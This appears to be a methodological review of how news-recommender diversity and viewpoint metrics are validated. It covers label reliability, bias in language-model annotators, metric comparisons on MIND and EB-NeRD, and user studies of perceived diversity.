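Accuracy can flatter a model when a label is rare. Kunjar and colleagues looked for seven frames in 100 US articles about mpox. On average, each frame occurred in 20% of the articles, so a program that never found any frame would be right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

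κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The program that never finds a frame gets 0. Kunjar and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as reasonably reliable.

Three other studies report kappa for labels close to what a viewpoint metric needs. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) labels whether sentences about the war in Ukraine favour or oppose somebody. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) labels bias in headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) labels the stance of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, for example whether an item blames someone or reassures.

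| Study | Label | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunjar and colleagues | Frames, 100 articles | 0.57, then 0.84 after discussion | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* | Stance, 150 sentences | 0.77 | 0.58 and 0.62 |
| Banik and colleagues | Bias, headlines and posts | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.34 |
| *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* | Stance, 153 news items | 0.48 | 0.89 |

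In the first three studies, the models agreed with people less than people eventually agreed with each other. The figure of 0.34 is for GPT-5 without definitions of the labels, and agreement improved substantially when Banik and colleagues supplied definitions. The measles study is the exception because of how disagreements between its coders were settled.

Other studies placed texts on a scale from left to right. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), language models rated segments of US television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers report high agreement with independent human coders, but agreement is easier to achieve on US cable news because the programmes are so far apart. Average scores ran from 30.5 for Rachel Maddow's programme to 84.6 for Sean Hannity's. On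 a front page where all the articles lie between 45 and 55, even small errors could hide the differences between them.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used 9,830 articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, center or right. Two models without special training scored 50 and 55 out of 100 on macro-F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and weights every category equally. One of them scored 72 after training on such articles.

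Averages also hide large differences between labels. In the mpox articles, Claude had a kappa of 0.95 for a frame about racial disparities and the stigma of the name "monkeypox", but only 0.42 for one about how strongly the authorities should respond. The first frame has distinctive words, while the second includes both calls for tougher measures and resistance to them, and the human coders also struggled with it at first. Banik and colleagues found that models relied on positive and negative words and confused the people an article quotes with its author. Such a model could label an article as favourable to the fuel tax because it quotes the finance minister at length, even if the journalist then refutes him.

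Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better on such articles. An evaluator would still have to test a new model on the metric's labels, because results vary widely between labels.

### Errors that favour one side

Many models label too many texts as centrist or neutral. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested models on 12,000 political articles, split equally between the categories, and all the proprietary models chose "center" too often. Llama 3.1, an open model, instead tended to place articles too far to the right. Kotte's three models labelled too many tweets about abortion as neutral. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but the models gave that label to between 27.9% and 43.9%.

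Labels that drift towards the center can make a polarised page look balanced. Suppose a newsroom wants equal shares of left, center and right, but its recommender selects half left-wing and half right-wing articles. Without rank weights, RADio gives this list a distance of 0.44 from the target. If software mislabels half of the articles on each side as center, the measured distance falls to 0.14.

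Other errors affect some parties more than others. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examines models that use debate speeches to predict how members of the European Parliament will vote. Accuracy fell most for two groups on the right and far right. The models treated words such as "climate" as signs of support, even when a speaker used them to argue against a proposal. They also tended to treat criticism as a wish to improve the proposal, although right-wing members often wanted the proposal rejected. A viewpoint metric with labels like these would count some right-wing opposition as support.

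The choice of labeller can change how political parties rank on a metric. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for comments under German parties' TikTok videos. All four sets of model labels showed more anti-immigrant comments for the centre-right CDU/CSU than for the far-right AfD. Crowd workers found roughly similar rates across the parties, between 19% and 26%, and did not put the CDU/CSU above the AfD. The CDU/CSU's videos often dealt with migration policy, so the models may have labelled some comments anti-immigrant just because they were about migration.

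A similar shortcut appears in Chatterjee's analysis. More favourable coverage of Donald Trump moved the expected label to the right for both human experts and models, but more so for the models. On a scale where left is 0, center is 1 and right is 2, a shift from fairly unfavourable to fairly favourable coverage moved the experts' label by 0.135, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.255 and Llama's by 0.316. Llama also supplied the sentiment scores, which may have strengthened its own result but can't explain the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the experts. After training on expert labels, GPT-4o-mini's figure fell to 0.158. If a model relies heavily on sentiment, its viewpoint label partly repeats the tone label, and metrics meant to measure viewpoint and tone separately will rise and fall together.

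The accuracy of stance labels also depends on the issue. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), 85% of a model's stance labels on environmental protection were correct, compared with 69% of its labels on law and order. A recommender that selects more crime stories would therefore have less reliable viewpoint scores than one that selects more climate stories.

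Testing for such bias is difficult when a party rarely departs from its usual line. The human-coded sample in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) contains only eight cases in which the AfD expressed solidarity with migrants. A model that labelled every AfD speech as hostile to migrants would therefore make only eight errors on the party's speeches, even though its labels would be based on the speaker's party, which viewpoint labels are meant to avoid.

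Dutta and colleagues repeated their main analysis with four other models of differing political leanings, and the findings held. This is a useful check against one model's quirks, but models can share errors. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often models place news articles too far left or too far right, and finds that Qwen and DeepSeek have very similar imbalances on all five topics tested. Agreement between those two would be weak evidence that either is right, just as COMPAS gains little support from agreeing with other programs that also count arrests.

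### Labels from journalists and audiences

Some broadcasters ask people to supply the labels. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describe a system at Swedish Radio that lets journalists mark whether their story addresses key public service goals. Journalists know things that software would have to guess, such as whom they tried to reach for comment. But they judge their own work, and if the recommender promotes stories with a certain tag, they have a reason to overuse it. Vrijenhoek adds that most journalists don't have time to supply detailed labels.

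The Dutch public broadcaster NPO relies instead on its daily audience survey, in which thousands of people rate the public value of programmes through a mobile app. These people have watched what they rate, but they also chose to watch it, so an interview with a party leader may be rated mostly by that party's supporters.

Meese and Herbertson want judgements from people who might never have opened the article. They call their method "civic ground truth", and plan to apply it in Australia in five steps:

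1. Collect everything that the website News.com.au publishes in one month.
2. Use software to describe each headline, including how famous the people in it are, how emotional it is and how unusual its combinations of words are.
3. Group articles with similar features and draw a sample from every group.
4. Ask a nationally representative panel to rate these articles for personal interest and public interest, after reading a short description of the public interest.
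5. Train a model to predict the ratings from the features, and apply it to other articles.

The 2025 paper describes the design but contains no ratings, because the survey had not yet been run. The fifth step looks the most vulnerable. The features describe the style of a headline and the fame of the people in it, which the software estimates from visits to their Wikipedia pages. "Prime minister presents budget" and "Prime minister returns from holiday" could have almost the same features but very different public value. The project could measure this problem by comparing predicted ratings with the panel's ratings for articles that were not used to train the model.

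The data also consist of headlines, images, authors' names and dates. Respondents can judge from these whether a subject matters, but not whether the article treats it fairly. Meese and Herbertson acknowledge that people may give answers that make them look public-spirited, and argue that this may support the project's aim. Their argument is reasonable if the construct is what citizens think society ought to value, but such answers would be a fault if the construct were what citizens find useful. A different approach is to label articles by their readers' politics, which shows who likes an article but not what it says.

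### Whose judgement should count

Who should label an article depends on the construct. Trained coders with clear rules are a sensible choice for judging whether an article supports the fuel tax, because the answer depends mostly on the text. Citizens are as entitled as journalists to judge whether a story matters to the country. Members of a minority may recognise a hostile portrayal that other readers overlook, and a majority vote among coders could then discard the most informed answer.

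Averages have the same problem. If half of the Australian panel gives a story 1 out of 5 for public interest and the other half gives it 5, the average is 3, the same as for a story that everyone rates 3. To allow for this, Meese and Herbertson plan to develop separate scores for groups with different civic priorities.

Language models do not seem to consistently agree more with one demographic group than with others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compares three models with human annotators on four datasets and finds that disagreement among the annotators predicted a model's agreement with them better than their demographic group did. The models are therefore least dependable on contentious texts, which matter most to a viewpoint metric. If people split evenly over an article, any single label contradicts half of them. An evaluator could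 instead compute the metric separately with each group's labels and report the range.

### Why agreement is not yet validity

Agreement between coders is evidence of reliability, but it supports validity only if the coders are judging the right thing. If people without a Wikipedia page are labeled as minority voices, two coders who look up the same names would have a kappa close to 1, but the label would still be a poor measure of minority voices.

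In the measles study, two coders disagreed about the stance of 67 of the 153 items. A third analyst settled the disagreements by applying the written rules. The model's labels matched the final labels with a kappa of 0.89, so it had evidently learned to reproduce what the rules prescribe. But if two trained coders disagree about 44% of the items, ordinary readers probably do too, and the final label may not match the stance they see in an item. For sentiment, most of the coders' disagreement was between neutral and positive. Merging those two of the three categories raised the coders' kappa from 0.37 to 0.78, but the label no longer distinguishes neutral items from positive ones.

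Discussion can have a similar effect. The two coders of the mpox articles raised their kappa from 0.57 to 0.84 by discussing their differences. They may have come to understand the frames better, or they may have learned each other's habits. Kunjar and colleagues warn of "coder frames", which exist in the coders' minds more than in the news. They tested every model against the labels of one of these coders, so a model's low score could partly reflect a reasonable difference of interpretation.

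Reliable labels can even give opposite results. Earlier researchers estimated the slant of US cable channels from their guests' campaign donations, and concluded that Fox News, CNN and MSNBC all moved to the right after the 2016 election. Dutta and colleagues analysed the programmes' language and found that Fox moved to the right but CNN and MSNBC moved sharply to the left. They argue that guest lists show who is visible but not how a channel talks about politics, since a channel can invite more Republicans and still criticise them more. RADio's count of politicians also measures who is visible.

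## Comparisons of metrics on recorded data

The two studies of US cable news reached opposite conclusions because one counted guests and the other analysed language. Researchers can look for such disagreements between metrics systematically by computing many metrics on the same recommendation lists. They take a site's log of who saw and clicked which articles, train several recommenders on it, and score every recommender's lists with every metric. This doesn't require showing the lists to readers, and anyone with the same log can repeat the comparison.

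### What to look for in the scores

Comparing metrics on recorded data can test their validity when theory predicts the result. For example, a metric of how closely recommendations match reading histories should show a closer match for a recommender that learns from those histories than for random selection. Metrics should also rank recommenders similarly if they measure the same value and differently if they measure different values. In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023) add two practical checks: whether a metric can distinguish between systems and whether its results hold when some labels are missing. They also argue that clicks and user studies cannot validate metrics about the worst-served users, because such data mostly reflect common needs. If so, comparing these metrics with others is one of the few empirical tests left.

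A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Six recommenders form 15 pairs. If two metrics rank 13 of those pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, tau is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

### Six recommenders on Microsoft's news data

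Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on MIND, a dataset from Microsoft's MSN News site that covers one million randomly sampled users between 12 October and 22 November 2019. They used four neural models trained to predict clicks (LSTUR, NAML, NPA and NRMS) and two baselines, one that recommends the most-clicked articles and one that selects at random. Each system ranked the articles that MSN had shown a user on a particular visit. These are the average scores for the top ten, with rank weights and JS divergence:

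| Metric | Four neural models | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG (accuracy) | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| ILD | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.92 | not computed |
| Calibration for topics | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration for complexity | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
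| Alternative Voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Calibration for topics behaves as predicted, since the neural models match readers' habits better than the baselines do. The difference also appeared when Vrijenhoek repeated the calculation with simplified code on a smaller version of MIND. LSTUR and NRMS averaged 0.575 and 0.572, while the baselines averaged 0.665 and 0.662, with lower scores meaning a closer match. But scores for individual lists varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and a quarter of the random lists matched their reader's history at least as well as the typical NRMS list. The metric can therefore distinguish a neural model from a baseline on average, but the score of a single list is weak evidence of which system produced it.

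The four neural models have nearly the same ILD, all close to the maximum of 1. Vrijenhoek and colleagues computed the distances from the words in the articles, giving rare words more weight, and two news texts seldom share many rare words. The high scores come from this distance function rather than the ILD formula. When Heitz and colleagues computed distances on MIND from category labels instead, ILD ranged from 0.618 for LSTUR to 0.764 for NRMS.

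### Why random lists look least like the supply

Random selection serves as a control. Because it doesn't favor any party or tone, Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect it to reflect the supply. Yet it has the highest divergence on every metric, and its Representation score is about twice that of any other system. A critical newsroom that wants high divergence would therefore choose random selection if it took the scores at face value, a conclusion the researchers call moot.

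The short-list effect explains why random lists don't score 0, but it also affects the neural models' lists. A model trained on clicks could diverge half as much as a random draw from the same supply only if its lists matched the supply's mix of parties more closely than random lists do, which it wasn't trained to do.

The scores of the most-popular baseline make this even harder to believe. Many articles in MIND have one click or none, and this baseline breaks ties at random. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give this as the reason its accuracy is so close to that of random selection. The two baselines should then score similarly on the other metrics too. They do on Calibration for topics, but on the three metrics that compare lists with the supply, random selection scores 1.4 to 2 times as high as the most-popular baseline.

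This pattern suggests that the random lists, or the supply used to score them, differed from those of the other systems. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say they made the random selection later in the pipeline, which is why it has no ILD score, but they don't explain its high divergence. Heitz and colleagues, who scored lists of 20 articles without rank weights, did not find the same anomaly. On MIND, random selection scored 0.301 for Representation, compared with 0.280 to 0.305 for three neural models. On EB-NeRD, the Danish dataset, random selection scored 0.366, compared with 0.362 to 0.372 for the same models. The anomaly therefore probably comes from Vrijenhoek and colleagues' experiment rather than from the metric.

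Even in a sound experiment, the result can depend on whether an evaluator pools the recommended lists before scoring them or scores each list and then averages the scores. MIND's validation data, the part set aside for testing, covers one day, on which sport made up 16.3% of the articles that MSN showed to users. Sport also made up 16.3% of random selection's top fives, taken together, and 27.5% of LSTUR's. The pooled random lists therefore match the supply, but the average of their separate scores shows a divergence from it. A newsroom should pool the lists first to find out whether its recommender favours sport overall. To find out whether individual readers get a lopsided page, it has to score each list separately, because a reader who sees only sport and one who sees none can cancel out in the pool.

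### How design choices change the results

Vrijenhoek and colleagues also computed all the scores with KL divergence, and state that KL ranks the systems in the same order as JS. Their tables show this for only four of the six metrics. On Representation, the most-popular baseline has the third-lowest score under JS and the lowest under KL, so the tau between the two rankings is 0.73. On Fragmentation, the most-popular baseline swaps places with NPA, and the tau is 0.87.

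These changes may be noise. Under JS, the most-popular baseline scores only 0.004 above the system with the lowest Representation score, and the KL scores come from a sample of 35,000 users. But the two formulas also score the same lists differently. Random selection's Representation score is about twice the neural models' under JS and about ten times theirs under KL, which penalises missing categories much more. Before calling one system more representative than another, an evaluator should at least check that both formulas rank them in the same order.

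Weighting articles by rank also affects the comparison. Without rank weights, LSTUR and the most-popular baseline had similar distributions of Fragmentation scores, but with them LSTUR's scores were higher. The researchers consider this an advantage because the metric distinguishes the systems better. This is evidence that the metric is sensitive, but a metric can separate two systems for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. With rank weights, the scores also settle after about ten articles, because articles further down the list count for little.

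To examine design choices more closely, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used Calibration for topics, because MIND supplies the categories and labelling software can't distort the result. Switching to subcategories raised the average score from about 0.6 to about 0.8 but left the pattern across recommenders roughly the same. Recommenders can therefore be compared on calibration at either level with much the same result, but whether 0.7 is a good score depends heavily on which level is used.

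Longer reading histories go with lower scores, so comparing a site's new readers with its regulars is risky. Adding each user's recent clicks to the history lowered the scores slightly and made them steadier. Part of that improvement resulted from the setup, because the analysis used training data and the models had learned to predict those same clicks.

The same lists can also be used to answer different questions. Averaging by user can show whom the system serves badly, and comparing the lists with the site's whole output can show which users receive a selection very different from what the newsroom offers. In the later test on the smaller version of MIND, the two baselines looked alike when averaged over time but differed when averaged by user, and a single Calibration score leaves out such differences.

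### Variety and representation on the same labels

Vrijenhoek and colleagues designed Representation to measure something that ILD misses, so the two metrics should sometimes disagree even when they use the same party labels. The results of Heitz and colleagues can be used to check this. They scored 24 systems on each of three datasets: EB-NeRD, MIND and NeMig, a German collection of news about migration. Fifteen of the systems were re-ranked versions of three neural models. Some re-rankers aimed for a fixed mix of parties and tones. Others simulated a reader's clicks, then demoted articles that resembled the ones already clicked.

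On EB-NeRD, re-ranking LSTUR's lists for a simulated reader who mostly clicked on the top articles raised their ILD by party only from 0.343 to 0.344, but raised their Representation score from 0.372 to 0.731. The lists were as varied by party as before, but their mix of parties was much further from the mix in the supply, which ILD does not measure.

Across all 24 systems, tau between Representation and ILD by party is 0.22 on EB-NeRD, 0.32 on MIND and 0.03 on NeMig. The exact values mean little because the re-ranked systems are not independent, but they are low enough to show that Representation does not simply duplicate ILD. This is discriminant evidence, but it doesn't show that Representation measures viewpoints, because any measure of distance from the supply's party mentions would pass the same test.

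Researchers also disagree about which scores are good. Heitz and colleagues set the ideal value of Calibration at 0, a perfect match with the reader's history. *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* (Slokom, Daniil and Hollink, 2024) treats higher Calibration scores as a sign of more diversity. A claim that a method "improves" Calibration is therefore meaningless unless it says whether the score should rise or fall.

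Slokom and colleagues tried to diversify recommendations by adding a few items from unfamiliar categories to users' profiles before training. They compared Calibration with two descriptive metrics, coverage (the number of different items recommended) and an evenness score based on the Gini index, a measure of inequality. On a dataset of book ratings, Calibration scores rose for every algorithm, but the descriptive scores did not. When they added 10% to each profile, ItemKNN's Calibration score rose from 0.194 to 0.291, while its coverage fell from 683 books to 602 and its evenness score from 0.35 to 0.22.

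With 1% added to the profiles in this experiment, the most-popular baseline's Calibration score rose from 0.178 to 0.309. Its accuracy, coverage and evenness stayed the same to the last reported digit, so it almost certainly recommended the same books, and the increase must come from the profiles or from the calculation. A divergence compares recommendations with a reference, so an evaluator who changes both the recommender and the reference can't attribute a new score to the recommender.

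### A direct test of convergent and discriminant validity

The most explicit test of this kind concerns equal access, the idea that a system should be judged by how well it serves the users it serves worst. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) contrasts this with the usual practice of averaging over users. Suppose one system gives three users scores of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives each user 0.3. The first has the higher average (0.33 against 0.30), but the second serves the worst-off users better.

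Diaz recommends a method called leximin, which compares the worst-served user of each system, then the second-worst if those are tied, and so on. Comparing only the worst-served users is useless in practice because almost every system fails somebody completely. On each of the three recommendation datasets that Diaz used, all 21 systems tied on that comparison, while leximin ranked them without ties.

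To test convergent validity, Diaz computed tau between leximin and other measures that emphasise badly served users, such as the share of users who get at least one relevant item in the top ten. To test discriminant validity, he compared leximin with the average and with leximax, which starts from the best-served user.

| Dataset | Measures for badly served users | Average | Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|
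| MovieLens (films) | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| BeerAdvocate (beers) | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LibraryThing (books) | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The convergent evidence is good, but the discriminant evidence is weak. On LibraryThing, leximin agrees more closely with the average than with one of the measures for badly served users. Its tau is 0.84 even with leximax, which starts from the opposite end. Leximin was more distinct from the average on 24 sets of search results, where tau between the two was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Diaz therefore has a reasonable case for leximin in search, but on these recommendation data, choosing a system by leximin would often give the same result as choosing by the average.

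A likely reason is that some recommenders are better than others for almost every user. Any two measures of usefulness will then agree, whichever users they give more weight. The same could happen with viewpoint metrics if a comparison includes both good and very poor recommenders. A better test would use recommenders of similar accuracy that differ in the viewpoints they select.

### Changing the frames on purpose

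Researchers can also change the recommendation lists in a known direction and check whether the metrics change as expected. Dattawad and colleagues did this with frames, using software to assign each article one of 15, such as "economic" or "morality". They then varied a recommender setting from −1 to 1. At −1 the recommender favoured frames unlike those in the reader's history, at 0 it ignored frames, and at 1 it favoured similar ones. They tested this on Portuguese-language news from the Brazilian company Globo and on EB-NeRD.

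Calibration for frames measures how far the frames in the list are from those in the reader's history, so it should fall as the setting rises. Representation here measures the distance between the frames in the list and those in the whole dataset, and it is not clear whether this should rise or fall with the setting.

| Setting | Globo, Calibration | Globo, Representation | EB-NeRD, Calibration | EB-NeRD, Representation |
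|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unfamiliar frames) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0 (frames ignored) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 1 (familiar frames) | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The Globo results match the prediction. On the Danish data, Calibration is as high when the recommender favours familiar frames as when it avoids them, and Representation moves in the opposite direction from the Globo data. Dattawad and colleagues point out that the Danish readers' histories already covered 11.8 frames on average, compared with 3.8 for Globo, which left less room for new ones. This can explain a small effect, but not why favouring familiar frames moved the lists away from readers' histories.

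The labels may be part of the problem. The software chose the right frame for 67% of the articles in its original English test set, but for only 53% of 300 Portuguese articles. It did especially badly on "morality", "fairness and equality" and "quality of life". In the Danish dataset, it labelled 51% of articles as either "morality" or "fairness and equality", and just 0.3% as "political". Morality alone accounts for a third of the articles, which is hard to believe for a tabloid with so much sport, crime and entertainment. If many of these labels are wrong, a recommender that appears to favour a familiar frame may be favouring something else.

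Frames also overlap with other labels. They accounted for 38% of the variation in sentiment between Globo articles and 20% between Ekstra Bladet articles. The association between frame and category, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 for Globo and 0.33 for Ekstra Bladet. These figures support Dattawad and colleagues' conclusion that frames don't merely repeat the categories. But most of Globo's categories are Brazilian states, so its 0.25 mainly describes how frames vary by region. For the same reason, calibration by category on the Globo data mostly measures whether readers get news from the states they usually read about.

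The study also compares the normative scores with the accuracy metrics AUC, MRR and nDCG, which it calls descriptive. These show how much accuracy is lost when diversity increases. Moving the setting from 0 to −1 reduced AUC from 0.78 to 0.67 on Globo and from 0.61 to 0.56 on EB-NeRD. Accuracy metrics can't show whether Representation agrees with a measure of variety. The study's closest thing to such a measure is a count of different frames per user, which barely changed with the setting.

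### What the public datasets leave out

All these results depend on a few logs that companies have released. MIND covers six weeks in 2019, during which the United States held no national election. A viewpoint metric matters most during a campaign, when the parties compete for attention and the supply of political news changes daily. Good results from those six weeks are weak evidence of how the metric would perform during a campaign.

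Much of MIND is also soft news such as sport and lifestyle, although Vrijenhoek and colleagues intend the DART metrics mostly for hard news. Dattawad and colleagues chose the Globo dataset and Ekstra Bladet's EB-NeRD because they contain the most hard news among datasets with click histories. Even so, sport and entertainment each make up 17% of EB-NeRD, and the lingerie section, Page 9, makes up nearly 8%. NeMig covers a political subject, but it has only 3,242 users, whose histories average fewer than six articles. Heitz and colleagues suspect that this is too little data for some of the models.

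Test results on MIND can depend heavily on one day's events, because its validation set covers only one day. Sport received 25% of the clicks that day, twice its share in the six days of training data. A recommender that recommends a lot of sport may have learned a lasting habit of its readers or reacted to that day's events. MIND also keeps each user's history fixed, even if they return several times, so researchers can't observe how recommendations and reading influence each other.

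These comparisons also leave out readers without a history. Vrijenhoek notes that most visitors to news sites are not logged in, arrive from a search engine or social media, and leave straight away. Calibration is undefined for someone with no recorded history, and a recommender that works well for regular readers may serve these visitors differently.

Even the supply is uncertain, because a log records what an earlier system showed users. In MIND, sport makes up 30% of all articles but only 12% to 16% of those that MSN showed. The RADio tests rank these preselected articles, rarely more than 20 at a time, and treat them as the supply. If MSN's system had already removed most articles about a small party, a recommender could get a perfect reflective score even though it never had the chance to select them.

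### Agreement without validity

Two metrics may agree on recorded data because they count the same labels. On EB-NeRD, Heitz and colleagues also computed a Gini index for parties. If a lower index counts as more diverse, its ranking of the 24 systems correlates with the ranking from ILD by party (tau = 0.73). Both metrics depend on how evenly the articles are spread over the same party groups, so they would agree about as well if the software had assigned the parties at random.

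A shared formula can have a similar effect. KL and JS divergence compare the same two distributions, so their agreement on four of the six RADio metrics gives little independent support to either. Splitting a category usually raises both scores, and a short list inflates both.

Metrics can also agree where no theory predicts it. In the RADio results for MIND, Calibration for complexity and Alternative Voices rank all six recommenders in the same order. The first compares the difficulty of recommended articles with that of articles in the reader's history, and the second compares how often recommended articles and articles in the supply mention people without Wikipedia pages. All six metrics put random selection last, so only the order of the other five systems varies. If that order were pure chance, the probability that at least one of the 15 pairs of metrics agreed perfectly would be roughly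 one in eight, so with this few systems even a tau of 1 can be a coincidence.

Convergent evidence is stronger when the metric is compared with a measure that uses neither the same labels nor the same formula. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest human evaluation, with input from editorial teams, for Activation, Representation and Alternative Voices. For Representation, people could read the articles in a list and judge which views it contains, without seeing the party counts. If their judgements ranked the recommenders in the same order as the metric, shared labelling errors could not explain the agreement.

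## Studies of whether people notice what the metrics report

Human judgements can provide the independent comparison that shared labels and formulas can't. Researchers have collected them mainly for intra-list similarity (ILS), by showing people lists with different scores and asking how diverse each list looks. ILS is the average similarity between all pairs of items in a list, and is the inverse of ILD.

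### Four studies of films and recipes

Researchers often choose a similarity function because they have the data for it, and assume users would agree with the scores. In *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) tested this assumption in four online studies. They recruited 791 crowdworkers and kept the answers of the 531 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw three lists of seven films or seven recipes and rated from 1 to 5 how diverse, how varied and how similar the items seemed.

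Two of the studies calculated similarity from users' past ratings. A technique called matrix factorisation turns the ratings into a row of numbers for each item, and items that appeal to the same people get similar numbers. The other two studies used descriptions of the items: genres for films, and ingredients and cooking directions for recipes. To obtain realistic lists, the researchers generated recommendations for ten random users and picked the lists with the lowest, a medium and the highest ILS. These are the average ratings for diversity:

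| Items | Similarity based on | Participants | Low ILS | Medium ILS | High ILS | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Users' ratings | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Recipes | Users' ratings | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Films | Genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | No |
| Recipes | Ingredients and directions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

The function based on ratings worked for films but not for recipes. Jesse and colleagues report correlations only for the first film study, in which ILS had a correlation of −0.39 with perceived diversity, 0.44 with perceived similarity and −0.37 with perceived variety (the paper omits the minus sign from the last figure). That study included a list of Batman films, which scored only 2.37 for diversity. A real recommender would seldom produce such a uniform list, so the correlations would probably be weaker for ordinary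 lists.

In the first recipe study, participants reliably noticed a lack of diversity only in a hand-picked list of muffin recipes. A list of popular recipes had the lowest intra-list similarity (ILS), yet participants rated its diversity at 3.80, lower than that of the ordinary list with high ILS.

Jesse and colleagues conclude that ILS can be a good proxy for perceived diversity, but that researchers have to validate each version for each application. The evidence against the genre version is weaker than it looks in the table. Its scores differed in the expected direction, only 55 people took part, and each level of ILS had only one list, so the result may depend on those particular films. When asked how they judged films, participants named genre more often than any other criterion. Jesse and colleagues suggest combining genre with other information, such as the plot.

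Even in the two studies with significant differences, participants found the lists with low and medium ILS equally diverse. A developer who lowers ILS from medium to low could therefore report an improvement that users would not notice.

The order of the items made no detectable difference to diversity ratings either when Jesse and colleagues rearranged some lists to put similar items next to each other or far apart. The film results are more reliable than the recipe results, because the paper's table for recipes prints identical figures for two pairs of different lists, which looks like a copying error. An earlier experiment by Ge and colleagues had suggested that order matters, but it used twelve items and more extreme contrasts. RADio's rank discount assumes that people overlook items further down a list. The new result isn't evidence against that assumption, because participants had to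 say how well they knew each of the seven items and so could not overlook any.

### Small differences and irrelevant items

Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, avoided the problem of a single list per level by generating lists to suit each participant's taste. Their 216 participants saw three lists of eight films or books side by side and dragged each to a point on a scale from least to most diverse. A setting that ran from 0 (relevance only) to 1 (diversity only) controlled how the lists were generated.

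The correlation between this setting and perceived diversity was only 0.25, and it was 0.30 for differences between lists on the same screen. Participants put two lists in the right order 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 70% of the time when one list had a low setting and the other a high one, but they could not tell medium settings apart.

Large differences are easier to notice. Robinson and Brown (2021), in *Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity*, gave 92 listeners three kinds of song lists. The first was an algorithm's top ten. The second was ten songs chosen from the algorithm's top thousand to be as different from each other as possible. The third was ten songs chosen the same way, but after removing songs in genres the listener seldom or never played. Listeners recognised both diversified lists as more diverse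 than the top ten.

Dokoupil and colleagues also found that the best similarity function depends on the domain. When they calculated ILD from the tags that users attach to items, its correlation with perceived differences was 0.38 for books but −0.16 for films. In a separate task, participants chose the most diverse of three lists, each slightly diversified using a different metric. For films, 55 people chose the list built with a genre metric and 20 chose the one built with ratings, although Jesse and colleagues had found that ratings worked better than genres. The genre metric in the later study used a different formula, which rewards covering many genres without repetition, so these results don't support a general rule of using genres for films.

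People may also mistake poor recommendations for diverse ones. In the same task, the list that a participant chose had the lower predicted relevance in 61% of comparisons, so relevance predicted choices as well as the best diversity metric did. Dokoupil and colleagues suspect that impressions of relevance and diversity overlap when lists differ only slightly. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a study of product recommendations, likewise found that participants rated more relevant items as less diverse. If this tendency is general, a recommender could appear more diverse simply because its recommendations became less relevant.

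People also mean different things by "diverse". In Dokoupil and colleagues' study, 59% of participants chose "a mix of very different items" as the definition of diverse recommendations, while 33% chose "items unlike those they already knew". The second definition compares the list with the user's history, as Calibration does, so ILD doesn't measure it. However, participants who chose it did not judge the lists noticeably differently from other participants.

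Because of such differences, some researchers measure perception separately from the computed scores. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) combines a questionnaire on perceived diversity with formulas applied to the films that users selected. The questionnaire had high internal consistency (0.88, where 1 is perfect), and the formulas showed similar trends. Both results are evidence of reliability, but neither can show that the formulas measure the diversity users perceive.

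### Pairs of items, and why news is harder

ILS is an average over pairs, so it can be no better than the similarity scores of individual pairs. Jesse and colleagues review several studies that tested such scores directly. In one, Colucci and colleagues asked people whether two films were similar, and participants agreed unanimously on 62% of the pairs. The best of three algorithms had a precision of only 0.55, so people disagreed with 45% of the pairs it classified as similar. Wang and colleagues later used the human judgements to build a recommender, and users preferred its suggestions to those of a version built without the judgements. The judgements therefore contained useful information that the algorithms had not captured.

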